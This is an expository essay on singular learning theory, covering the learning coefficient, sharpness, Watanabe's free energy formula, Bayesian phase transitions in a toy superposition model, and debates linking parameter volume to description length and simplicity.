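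In the linear network, the second shortcut, taking half the rank, gives the correct λ except where the two families of solutions meet. It gives 21/2 in one family and 7 in the other. Where they meet, the rank drops to 12, so the shortcut gives 6, but λ is still 7.

In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Giacomo Graziani proves that, for networks with power activations and Gaussian observation noise, λ is half the rank if the rank takes its maximum value k at every best parameter. The rank here is that of the map from parameters to functions, which equals the rank of the Hessian at a perfect fit. Near each such parameter, a change of coordinates turns the map into a projection that keeps k coordinates and discards the others, so the loss behaves like a sum of k squares and m = 1. A drop in rank at even one best parameter can make this formula fail. For example,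 when the network computes ba²x², λ is ½ if the true coefficient of x² is nonzero, but if it is zero, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴ and λ falls to ¼.

The note also gives an upper bound on λ where the rank drops to some r < k while every neuron is still in use. There, λ is at most (D + r)/4, where D is the number of parameters minus the number of independent rescalings. This is because the loss rises quadratically in r directions, which contribute ½ each to λ, and no faster than a fourth power in the other D − r directions, which contribute at most ¼ each.

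Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, show that if the activation in these networks raises its input to a high enough power, the rank drops exactly at settings where some neuron is inactive or duplicates another, so that a smaller network could compute the same function. The power has to be very high, more than 18 for a two-layer network at most two units wide. They then set λ equal to half the rank, which assumes that the quadratic approximation to the loss is exact. That assumption fails at some of the settings they identify, such as those where a spare neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and half the rank is then only a lower bound on λ.

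Zero eigenvalues are even harder to interpret away from the minima. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) finds whole regions of parameter space where the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues although the slope of the loss isn't zero. The directions with zero eigenvalues in those regions generally don't come from the network's global symmetries.

### Sharpness and flat minima

Sharpness, an older measure in machine learning of the landscape around a solution, describes how steeply the loss rises nearby. Researchers often measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or the sum of its eigenvalues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two claims that people often conflate. One is that flat minima generalise better, meaning they predict better on new data. The other is that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes, which are the flat ones.

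*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) recounts a basic problem with such measures, which Laurent Dinh and colleagues found in 2017. Different parameters of one network can compute the same function and still have arbitrarily different sharpness. The network q ReLU(wx) with true slope 2 is an example. If the excess loss is scaled to (wq − 2)², the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian on the ridge wq = 2 is 2(w² + q²). This eigenvalue is 10 at (w, q) = (1, 2) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.02), although the network's outputs at the two points are identical for every input.

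The local learning coefficient is ½ at both points. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change the constant c in the volume law but not λ or m.

Because of this invariance, λ does not measure how sharp an ordinary peak is; the curvature affects only c. The losses a² + b² and 100a² + 100b² both have λ = 1, although the area where the loss is below any given small tolerance is 100 times larger for the first. The invariance holds only for smooth changes of parameters with smooth inverses. Replacing a parameter w by u³ is not such a change, because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. It turns the loss w² into u⁶, and with a uniform prior on u the coefficient falls from ½ to 1/6.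 So λ depends on how a model represents its functions as well as on the functions themselves.

Researchers have tried to improve sharpness measures by making them insensitive to rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information to define a version of sharpness that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In image-classification experiments, this version tracked generalisation in ways that ordinary sharpness did not, although the practical estimate is not exactly invariant.

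Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, identify a difficulty besides rescaling. They found that weight decay, data augmentation and even a training method designed to seek flat minima often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. They argue that some functions, such as those with tight boundaries between classes, need sharper minima. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, offer another reason for the conflicting results. They prove that low sharpness limits how strongly a network's internal activations respond to small changes in the input, and suggest that sharpness measures this compression directly and generalisation only indirectly.

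The most systematic recent test is more favourable to sharpness, with some conditions. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four measures of sharpness, all adjusted for the size of the weights, with four measures of complexity, such as the norm of the weights. They then looked at pairs of trained networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. Suitable pairs of measures explained generalisation well across many architectures and training methods, though some cases remained unexplained. The size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness mattered a great deal, and measures based on the Hessian alone could fail where measures based on larger perturbations succeeded.

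That finding counts against using second derivatives to predict generalisation, but it also raises a difficulty for λ, which is likewise defined by a limit at ever smaller scales. When c is small but nonzero, the loss c²w² + w⁴ behaves like w⁴ except very close to its minimum, so over most of the range of losses the volume shrinks roughly like ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient is still ½, because it depends only on the behaviour closest to the minimum, even if little of the practical range of losses lies there.

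## How Bayesian model selection weighs fit against degeneracy

After n observations, a parameter with excess loss K(w) has a likelihood roughly exp(−nK(w)) times that of the best parameters. This factor is close to one if K(w) is well below 1/n, and negligible if K(w) is many times larger than 1/n. The posterior therefore fills roughly the region where the excess loss is below 1/n, so the amount of data sets the scale at which the shape of the loss matters. By the volume law, the prior volume of that region is about n^(−λ), with an extra factor of (log n)^(m−1) if the multiplicity m is above 1. The evidence is roughly this volume times the likelihood of the best parameters. Minus its logarithm is the free energy:

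F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

In Watanabe's free energy formula, w₀ is a best parameter, L(w₀) is its loss on the n observations, and O(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of n and is smaller for more degenerate solutions. For a regular model, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

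### Deriving the leading terms

To get the terms exactly, ignore the luck in the data for a moment, so that the loss at w is L(w₀) + K(w). The evidence is then

Z = exp(−nL(w₀)) × ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The exponential depends on w only through K(w), so one can add up the prior volume level by level, which turns the integral into ∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε). Integrating by parts and substituting t = nε gives

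∫ e^(−t) V(t/n) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Only moderate values of t contribute much. When n is large they correspond to tiny tolerances t/n, where the volume law applies and V(t/n) ≈ c t^λ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The remaining integral, of t^λ e^(−t), is the gamma function Γ(λ + 1), which doesn't depend on n. Hence

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

and minus the logarithm of this gives the second and third terms of the formula, plus the constant −log(c Γ(λ + 1)). For the ordinary peak a² + b², with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, c is π/4 and the result is 0.785/n. For the ridge a², c is 1 and the result is 0.886/√n. Direct integration gives the same values.

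Real data vary randomly, so in Watanabe's proof the excess loss measured on the sample is K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ(w), where ξ is a random function that approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. Multiplying by −n and writing t for nK(w) gives −t + √t ξ(w), in which n no longer appears. The random variation therefore changes only the bounded remainder. The hard part of the proof is that ξ has the form 0/0 at the best parameters, and resolving the singularities gives it a definite value there.

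The same substitution gives a way to measure λ. If we raise the likelihood to a power β before forming the posterior, the average of nK(w) under this flattened posterior is about λ/β. Setting β to 1/log n makes the average about λ log n, which is the penalty in the formula. Watanabe based his "widely applicable" information criterion on this fact, and Lau and colleagues use it to estimate λ in the neighbourhood of a single solution.

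For the ordinary posterior (β = 1), the average of nK(w) is only about λ. The rest of the penalty is the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the free energy exactly as the posterior average of nL(w) plus this relative entropy. For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the two parts are 67.8 and 1.6 nats. The best single parameter has a loss of 67.3 nats over the 100 tosses, so averaging over the posterior adds about half a nat, as λ = ½ implies.

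### What the formula assumes

Watanabe's theorem requires independent observations from one fixed source. The parameter space must be compact (closed and bounded), with a best parameter in its interior. The log-likelihood must also be analytic in the parameters. Networks with ReLU units break this last condition because their loss has corners. Pepin Lehalleur says the theory might be redeveloped for such functions, but that the practical solution is to treat them as close enough to analytic, which seems to work.

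The prior must be smooth, and the values of λ given so far hold only if it is also positive at the best parameters. A prior can remove the advantage of degenerate solutions entirely. For example, Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singular parameters. Watanabe notes that with this prior, λ is at least d/2 even in a singular model.

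There is also a condition on variance. For each w, take the log of the ratio of an observation's probability under the best parameter to its probability under w. The mean of this log ratio is K(w), and the mean of its square must be at most a constant times K(w). This holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular at its best parameter, but can fail if neither is true.

Chance differences in fit can outweigh differences in degeneracy. Suppose a coin is fair, but the closest a model can come is a 0.4 or a 0.6 probability of heads. The two settings have the same expected loss, so K is zero at both. Yet each toss favours one of them by 0.41 nats, and after 10,000 tosses their log-likelihoods typically differ by about 41 nats, while a difference of 1 in λ contributes only 9.2 nats. The typical difference in log-likelihood grows like √n, which is faster than any multiple of log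 n.

Finally, n must be large, and the theorem doesn't say how large.

### Posterior odds between two solutions

The formula also applies to each region when a parameter space is divided into regions with their own best parameters. The evidence is the sum of the regions' contributions, and each region's share of that sum is its posterior probability. As *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains, the region with the lowest free energy dominates, because a region's posterior probability falls exponentially as its free energy rises above the minimum. A region 10 nats above the minimum is about 1/22,000 as probable as the lowest region.

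Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, subtract the free energies of two regions U and V, with best parameters u and v, to get the posterior log-odds. Leaving out the smaller terms,

log(odds of U against V) ≈ n(L(v) − L(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n,

where λ is now the local learning coefficient. The shift of posterior weight that follows from this formula is called internal model selection. If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the region with the lower λ gains.

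When a ridge with λ = ½ and a peak with λ = 1 fit equally well, the odds in favour of the ridge grow like √n, reaching about 100 to 1 at 10,000 observations and 1,000 to 1 at a million. If each region is a square of the kind used above and both have the same prior weight, including the constant factors raises the odds at 10,000 observations only to 113 to 1.

Multiplicity has a weaker effect than λ. The crossing a²b² and the ridge a² have the same λ but different multiplicities, so the odds between them grow only like log n. Integrating over the same squares gives odds of 5.6 to 1 in favor of the crossing at 10,000 observations and 7.9 to 1 at a million.

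A small difference in λ can take even longer to matter. At the cusp of the curve y² = x³, λ is only 1/12 lower than on the rest of the curve, so the odds in favour of the cusp grow like n^(1/12), a factor of about 3 at a million observations. Because this factor is so small, it matters how much of the curve one counts as the cusp's neighbourhood. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 and a million observations, the odds are about 4.3 to 1 if the neighbourhood extends to x = 0.25, and 2.4 to 1 if it extends to x = 0.15. In theory, the posterior eventually concentrates at the cusp, but no realistic data set would show this.

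"Equal loss" in these examples means equal loss on the observed data. If two regions contain the same best distribution, their best losses are equal on every data set. If their best distributions differ and only the expected losses are equal, as with the coin settings 0.4 and 0.6, chance differences in loss on the observed data can outweigh a difference in λ.

### When the more accurate solution takes over

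One solution may fit better while another is more degenerate. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, part of a tutorial series on the theory, computes such a case numerically for a one-parameter model with two minima, the flatter of which has a slightly higher loss. The flatter minimum has more posterior weight when the sample size n is small, but the more accurate one has more once n is large enough.

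The log-odds formula gives the point at which this happens. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the posterior prefers the degenerate solution as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

The rule has been used to argue that a simple but misaligned solution could prevail over the intended one. For example, if the degenerate solution has λ = 20 and the accurate one has λ = 50 and a loss lower by 0.01 nats per observation, the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss is 3,000. The accurate solution has the higher posterior probability once n / log n exceeds 3,000, which happens when n is about 31,000.

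The change is abrupt. Near the switch, each observation moves the log-odds by about 0.009 nats, so the odds go from 100 to 1 in favor of one solution to 100 to 1 in favor of the other within roughly 1,000 observations. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition, and they call the number of observations at which it occurs the critical sample size. The critical size varies between data sets. If the accurate solution matches the source exactly, random variation in the data changes the log-likelihood ratio by about 25 nats at this size, which is enough to move the switch by about 2,800 observations in either direction.

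A second result of Watanabe's concerns prediction. A Bayesian predicts the next observation by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. The expected loss of this averaged prediction exceeds the best possible loss by

λ/n,

apart from terms that shrink faster. The result follows from the free energy formula. The evidence for n + 1 observations equals the evidence for the first n times the predicted probability of the next one, so the loss on the next observation is the increase in F. On average the increase is L(w₀) plus λ log((n + 1)/n), and the second part is about λ/n. The linear network with 26 parameters and a true relationship of rank one has λ = 7, so its expected error after 1,000 examples is 0.007 nats. A regular model of the same size would have 0.013.

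The λ/n law depends on averaging over the posterior. If one instead uses the single parameter with the highest likelihood, the error depends on the largest value of the random function ξ on the set of best parameters. In singular models, this error can be much larger than λ/n, which is why Watanabe prefers Bayesian inference for them.

If the law holds within each region, the expected error is 0.01 + 20/n for the degenerate solution and 50/n for the accurate one. The two are equal at n = 3,000.

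| Observations | Log-odds in favour of the degenerate solution | Expected error, degenerate solution | Expected error, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 197 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 210 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 176 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 31,000 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −655 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

Between 3,000 and 31,000 observations, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the degenerate solution, even though the accurate solution predicts better. At 10,000, the degenerate solution has more than twice the expected error. This happens because the posterior odds depend on how well each solution has predicted every observation so far, starting with the first. The degenerate solution predicts better during the first 3,000 observations and builds up a lead of 210 nats. After that, the accurate solution gains on average with every observation, but it needs another 28,000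 to catch up. Watanabe notes more generally that the model and prior with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest expected loss on new data.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for such a switch in a small neural network that has to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b contains six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the others are zero.

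Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one input. In the solutions compared here, the vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.048, while the pentagon represents only five and has a loss of 0.069.

The loss at the hexagon and the pentagon rises quadratically in every direction that changes it, so each local learning coefficient λ is half the number of those directions. At the hexagon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, the ignored input's bias and the two entries of its column can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

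With these values, the switching rule predicts a transition from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 observations. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which was a standard Gaussian for every parameter. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its prior density is about 16 times lower, which raises the predicted transition to 601 observations.

To test the prediction, they generated ten data sets at each of a range of sample sizes, drew 3,000 parameters from the posterior for each data set, and classified the parameters by number of corners. The pentagon gave way to the hexagon between 600 and 700 observations, close to the prediction. Below 400 the classification became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into any agreement there.

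The match has two weak points. First, the prior density is only one part of the constant, and Chen and colleagues assumed it was the largest. Second, the published likelihood has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the published loss does not. Including that factor would move the predicted switch to about 1,300, so the agreement holds only if the sampling used the loss as defined in the paper.

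Chen and colleagues found the same polygons when they trained the network by gradient descent. Training stalled near one polygon and then moved quickly to another with a lower loss and a higher estimated λ. They conjecture that each such step has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but stress that neither kind of transition requires the other. For example, they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites their experiments as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and describes the connection with gradient descent as conjectural.

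### When constants outweigh λ

In the polygon network, the prior constant raised the predicted critical size by about a third. The effect can be larger in models with more parameters, because each parameter that the data determine adds its own constant.

Suppose a parameter w has a standard Gaussian prior and a best value near zero, and the excess loss rises as ½hw² away from that value. The parameter then contributes about ½ log(nh) to the free energy. The formula keeps ½ log n and treats ½ log h as part of the bounded remainder. In the example with coefficients 20 and 50, the difference could come from 60 additional parameters of this kind. With the same coefficients and losses, the switch occurs at 31,000 observations if h is 1 for all of them, as before, but at about 15,000 if h is 0.01 and about 46,000 if h is 100.

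Prior weight can reverse a comparison. At 10,000 observations, the ridge was favoured over the peak by 113 to 1 when both regions had the same prior weight. If the ridge's region has only a thousandth of the weight of the peak's, the peak is favoured by about 9 to 1, and the two are equally favoured only at nearly 800,000 observations. Such imbalances arise easily in high dimensions. If one region is half as wide as another in each of 100 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^100, or 69 nats. At 10,000 observations, its λ would have to be 7.5 lower to compensate.

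*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network where a chosen cost function stays below a fixed threshold. Unlike λ, this estimate includes the constant factor in the volume. It also applies to networks far from a minimum of the loss, though it depends on the threshold.

Even λ can be the wrong exponent for a given sample size, because it describes only the region closest to the minimum. Take the loss K(w) = c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, for which λ = ½. With 1,000 observations, the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over w is 0.292. The approximation based on w⁴ alone gives 0.322, while the one based on λ = ½ gives 0.560. At a million observations, the λ = ½ approximation is within 1 per cent of the true value, and the w⁴ approximation is more than three times the true value.

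Pepin Lehalleur counts examples like this in the theory's favour. When a regular model is close to a singular one, the classical formulas become accurate only for very large samples, and the singular model's coefficient works better for smaller ones. But using that coefficient requires knowing which nearby singular model applies at a given sample size. Watanabe's proofs contain bounds that hold for every sample size n, but in 2024 Pepin Lehalleur knew of nobody who had applied them.

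## What "simple" means: parameter volume, description length and complexity priors

A smooth, positive prior affects the free energy only through the bounded remainder, and any explicit preference for simplicity enters there too. A complexity prior weights each hypothesis according to the length of its description. An ordinary prior over weights, such as a Gaussian, has no such rule, but it can still favour simple functions if more weight settings compute them. People who say that neural networks prefer simplicity often don't say which of these two effects they mean.

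### Priors over programs

The best-known complexity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a program 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. The Solomonoff distribution M gives each string z the probability that the machine's output begins with z. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write it as

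M(z) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that the machine has read in full, and no further, when it writes the last bit of z.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The choice of universal machine changes this length by at most a constant, because each machine can run a translator for the others. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. A prior based on it can apply to anything with a description, including the planners and rewards that might explain an agent's behaviour.

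Each extra bit of description length adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to a hypothesis's free energy, regardless of the amount of data. A hypothesis that is 100 bits longer than another therefore has a penalty of 69 nats. If it fits better by 0.01 nats per observation, the better fit offsets the penalty after about 6,900 observations, but if the two fit equally well, the penalty is never offset.

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns the same idea into a practical criterion. A sender first describes a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. The best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest. Encoding the data takes nL(w) nats, so MDL also weighs fit against complexity.

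### Ties that data cannot break

For any two parameters w₁ and w₂, the posterior odds are

φ(w₁)/φ(w₂) × exp(n(L(w₂) − L(w₁))).

If both parameters give the observed data the same probability, the exponential equals one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind can't change these odds, so the prior alone determines the relative weight of any two points along a ridge of such parameters.

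In the four-parameter network q ReLU(wx + b) + c, for instance, the settings (w, b, q, c) = (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −½, 2, 0) fit the three training examples equally well but output 3 and 5 at x = 3. Under a standard Gaussian prior on each parameter, the first setting has 5.1 times the prior density of the second. If the source produces only the three training inputs, both settings continue to fit equally well, so the ratio of their posterior densities is still 5.1 after three million observations. If the prior's standard deviation were three times as large, the ratio would be 1.2.

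This seems to conflict with the posterior's tendency to concentrate around singular points. Take the crossing a²b² with a uniform prior. The origin and the point (0, ½) both have zero loss, so their posterior densities are equal at every sample size. But a square of side 0.2 centred on the origin has about 5 times the posterior weight of an equal square around (0, ½) at 10,000 observations, and 16 times at a million. The difference comes from the points off the axes, whose likelihoods differ. More of these points have near-zero loss around the origin than around (0, ½).

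The effect also depends on a smooth loss. In *My criticism of singular learning theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse (2023) gives the example of min(|a|, |b|), which is zero on the same two axes but has sharp corners. With that loss, the square around the origin holds about a tenth of the near-optimal area, however small the tolerance, so the posterior doesn't concentrate there.

In the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with a true slope of zero, every point on the two parameter axes computes the same function, so it may not matter where on them the posterior gathers. Ege Erdil raised this doubt in the discussion of a 2023 post, *My impression of singular learning theory*, where a reader had used the model to show what the theory adds. The reader replied that learning may stop before it reaches an exact solution. An error of +0.1 in both parameters gives a slope of 0.01 when measured from the origin,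 but 0.11 when measured from (0, 1).

### From volume to description length

To conclude that a function with low λ is simple, one has to show that a low λ gives the function a large volume of parameters and that functions with large volumes have short descriptions. Concluding that simple functions are selected also requires the separate claim that functions with short descriptions have large volumes.

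Erdil links volume and description length in a discrete setting. Suppose the parameters of a network are a string of N bits, and let P(f) be the share of the 2^N strings that compute the function f. Erdil takes −log P(f) as the complexity of f relative to that network and argues that it should approximate Kolmogorov complexity. If a large share of strings compute f, a description of the network plus a few bits can specify f. Conversely, if f is simple and the network is flexible, a few bits of the string should be enough to implement f, which leaves the rest free to vary.

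Only the first half of this argument holds in general. Leonid Levin's coding theorem implies, roughly, that

description length of f ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + description length of the network + a constant.

A function that takes up a millionth of parameter space therefore has a description of about 20 bits beyond the network itself. So a function with a very long description can occupy only a tiny share. But the inequality does not imply that a function with a short description occupies a large share. For example, if a "network" is just a table of outputs, with one parameter bit for each of 128 possible inputs, every function has the same share, 2^(−128), including the function that always outputs 0. Erdil accepts that the simple version of the argument fails when each function has only one parameter setting.

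In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks give simple functions a large share of parameter volume. They used functions that map seven bits to one, which have 128 possible inputs and number about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units each, and recorded which function each setting computed. They measured each function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv method, of the kind used in file compression, to its list of 128 outputs.

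When weights were drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the probability that a network computed a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, which nearly offset this fall, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. This is a strong bias towards simple functions, because almost all functions are complex.

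Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation to 8 in networks with the activation function tanh, which makes complex functions far more probable. Even then, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. The team trained networks with the original and the weakened bias on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random initialisations, and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker bias made significantly more test errors when the target was simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly among the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fit all 64 training labels did no better than chance.

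In another run, with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples from the strongly biased network contained no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while 10,000 from the weakly biased network contained none below about 70. Since the architecture stayed the same, this is better evidence for the role of the prior than a correlation, though the wider Gaussian also moves the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime.

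These experiments support the link between volume and simplicity, but they provide little evidence about λ. Mingard and colleagues count a function as fitting only if it gets every training label right, so its likelihood is either 1 or 0. As they point out, all differences in posterior probability among the functions that fit then come from the prior. Because a small enough change in the weights usually leaves every output on the same side of the threshold, each of these functions fills a region of positive volume. That volume doesn't shrink as the tolerance tightens, so the exponent is zero for all of them. The preference for simple functions therefore comes entirely from the constant factor, which λ does not measure.

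Vaintrob writes in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that because neural networks have so many parameters, the large-sample approximation can have a very large error at finite sample sizes, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters.

### Codes whose length depends on λ

A more direct connection between λ and description length comes from MDL. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extends the principle to singular models by constructing a code that first sends a parameter and then sends the data. If the model contains the true distribution, the message exceeds the ideal length by

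λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a bounded remainder, where the ideal is a code based on the true distribution itself.

This is because the sender can use any parameter with an excess loss of about 1/n, which adds only about one nat to the message over n observations. By the volume law, specifying the region of such parameters takes about λ log n nats. For the linear network with 26 parameters and λ = 7, this is about 70 bits after 1,000 observations, compared with 130 for a regular model of the same size.

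Troiani and Murfet extend the result to Solomonoff's distribution, which has no continuous parameters. They build a single program that imitates Bayesian learning for a given model. The program divides the parameter space into cells and picks one at random, with probability equal to its prior weight. Before the t-th observation, it subdivides the chosen cell and picks again until the error from using the cell's centre is at most 1/t² nats. It then draws the observation from the distribution at that centre.

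These errors total at most π²/6, or 1.64 nats, however long the program runs. The probability that the program produces a given data set is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the evidence Z. Random bits produce this program with some fixed probability, so −log M of the data is at most the free energy plus a constant. For data from a suitable true distribution, Solomonoff's code length then has an upper bound that includes a λ log n term. The proof requires the conditions of Watanabe's theorem and a finite set of outcomes, none with a probability too close to zero.

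The bound can be far from tight. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Writing the number 0.6 into a program adds a fixed length to the description, while the bound for the one-parameter model grows like ½ log n. With enough tosses, the fixed length is smaller. The same holds for any source that a program can sample from. So λ log n is the extra description length from learning the parameter from data within a particular model, and the source itself may have a much shorter description.

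### Skalse's polynomial

That difference is central to Skalse's criticism, which is aimed at the claim that short descriptions go with low λ. Skalse invents a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is f(1) = 1, and both the constant function f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. Setting the constant function's last term to 1 constrains five parameters, whereas setting the leading term of x⁴ constrains only one. Skalse therefore concludes that x⁴ has the lower λ and that the model will favour it, even though most people would call the constant function simpler.

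The example doesn't quite work as stated. With a single observation at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so the loss rises quadratically in one direction and λ is ½ at every solution. Any preference between x⁴ and 1 must therefore come from the prior. If the data cover enough values of x to determine the whole polynomial, each coefficient contributes ½ to λ whether its true value is 0 or 1. Then λ is 5/2 for both functions, and only the multiplicity differs (11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant).

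Replacing the products with powers, so that the coefficients are θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, repairs the example. When the data determine the polynomial, λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. With a uniform prior, the region where the squared errors in the coefficients add up to less than 0.0001 is about 270 times as large around x⁴ as around 1. Skalse's general point therefore stands, because Watanabe's theorems do not rule out models whose most degenerate parameters produce functions that people would consider complicated.

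Murfet agreed with this in the discussion below the post, but denied that it was an objection to the theory. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a machine from scratch, while λ measures how much it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. The latter depends on the model, and one can build a model where it is high for a constant function. Skalse had complained that the theory abstracts away from the map from parameters to functions. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the source of the data.

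Murfet also argued that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on the data people care about. The theory reduces that second question to why λ is low in those cases. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" the criticism, and Murfet accepted that some popular accounts had suggested the theory explains more.

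Other readers argued that the polynomial was unlike a neural network. If two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the bend between them disappears. Its position can then vary freely within the combined piece, so the simpler function gains a direction of degeneracy. Likewise, if a network of width four learns data generated by a network of width three, the spare unit creates degeneracy that would be absent if the source were more complex.

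The linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs shows the same pattern. Its learning coefficient λ is 3 if the true relationship is zero, 7 if it has rank one and 11 if it has rank two. When the true relationship is zero, the largest set of solutions has all six incoming weights at zero and the outgoing weights free, which gives λ = 6/2. When it has rank two, the 26 parameters determine 22 independent combinations, which gives λ = 22/2. Here, the functions with lower λ do take fewer numbers to describe.

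Skalse thought it very likely that low λ and simplicity go together in neural networks, but regarded this as an additional assumption about the map from parameters to functions. Skalse argued that if the map favours simple functions, the algebraic geometry is no longer needed to explain generalisation. The Boolean experiments partly support this, since their explanation uses volumes and not λ. That explanation still works only if the data come from a simple source, because no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible target functions.

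### Short programs and robust programs

λ can also differ between two programs that compute the same function, and the shorter one need not have the lower value. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this by placing ordinary programs in a continuous space. A universal machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape. They allow each entry of the code to have some probability of a misreading, and the machine reads the entry afresh each time it uses it. An ordinary program is a point in this space where all the error probabilities are zero. For a program that gives the right answers, the excess loss nearby behaves like the average squared probability of a wrong output.

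Suppose a program reads some entry once, and misreading it produces a wrong answer. If the probability of misreading is ε, the loss is about ε² and λ is ½ for that entry. If the program instead reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, a wrong answer requires at least two misreadings, which has probability about 3ε². The loss is then about 9ε⁴, and λ falls to ¼. With a uniform prior on ε, after 10,000 observations the region around the voting program has about six times the posterior weight of the region around the original program, although the voting program is longer.

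Their general result is that if a program still gives the right output after any C misreadings of the allowed kinds, then

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)),

where d is the number of kinds of error allowed. When C is 0, this is the usual bound of d/2.

The word "allowed" is an important restriction, which Murfet and Troiani state explicitly in the September 2026 version. If any entry can go wrong, so can the one that writes the final answer, and no later step can correct it. The instructions that carry out the vote can also go wrong. In the example above, voting subtracts ¼ for each entry it protects, while every new entry that can spoil the output may add up to ½. The bound applies only when the correcting parts are free of error. It is still an open question whether error correction lowers λ in the full space.

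Even without error correction, programs in this setting are highly degenerate. Murfet and Troiani analyse a small machine that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, run for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. Its code has 30 continuous parameters. The loss curves in only four of the 30 directions, so half the rank of the Hessian is 2, while a regular model of that size would have λ = 15. Errors in 24 directions have no effect to second order, and in the other two flat directions, changes to different parts of the code cancel.

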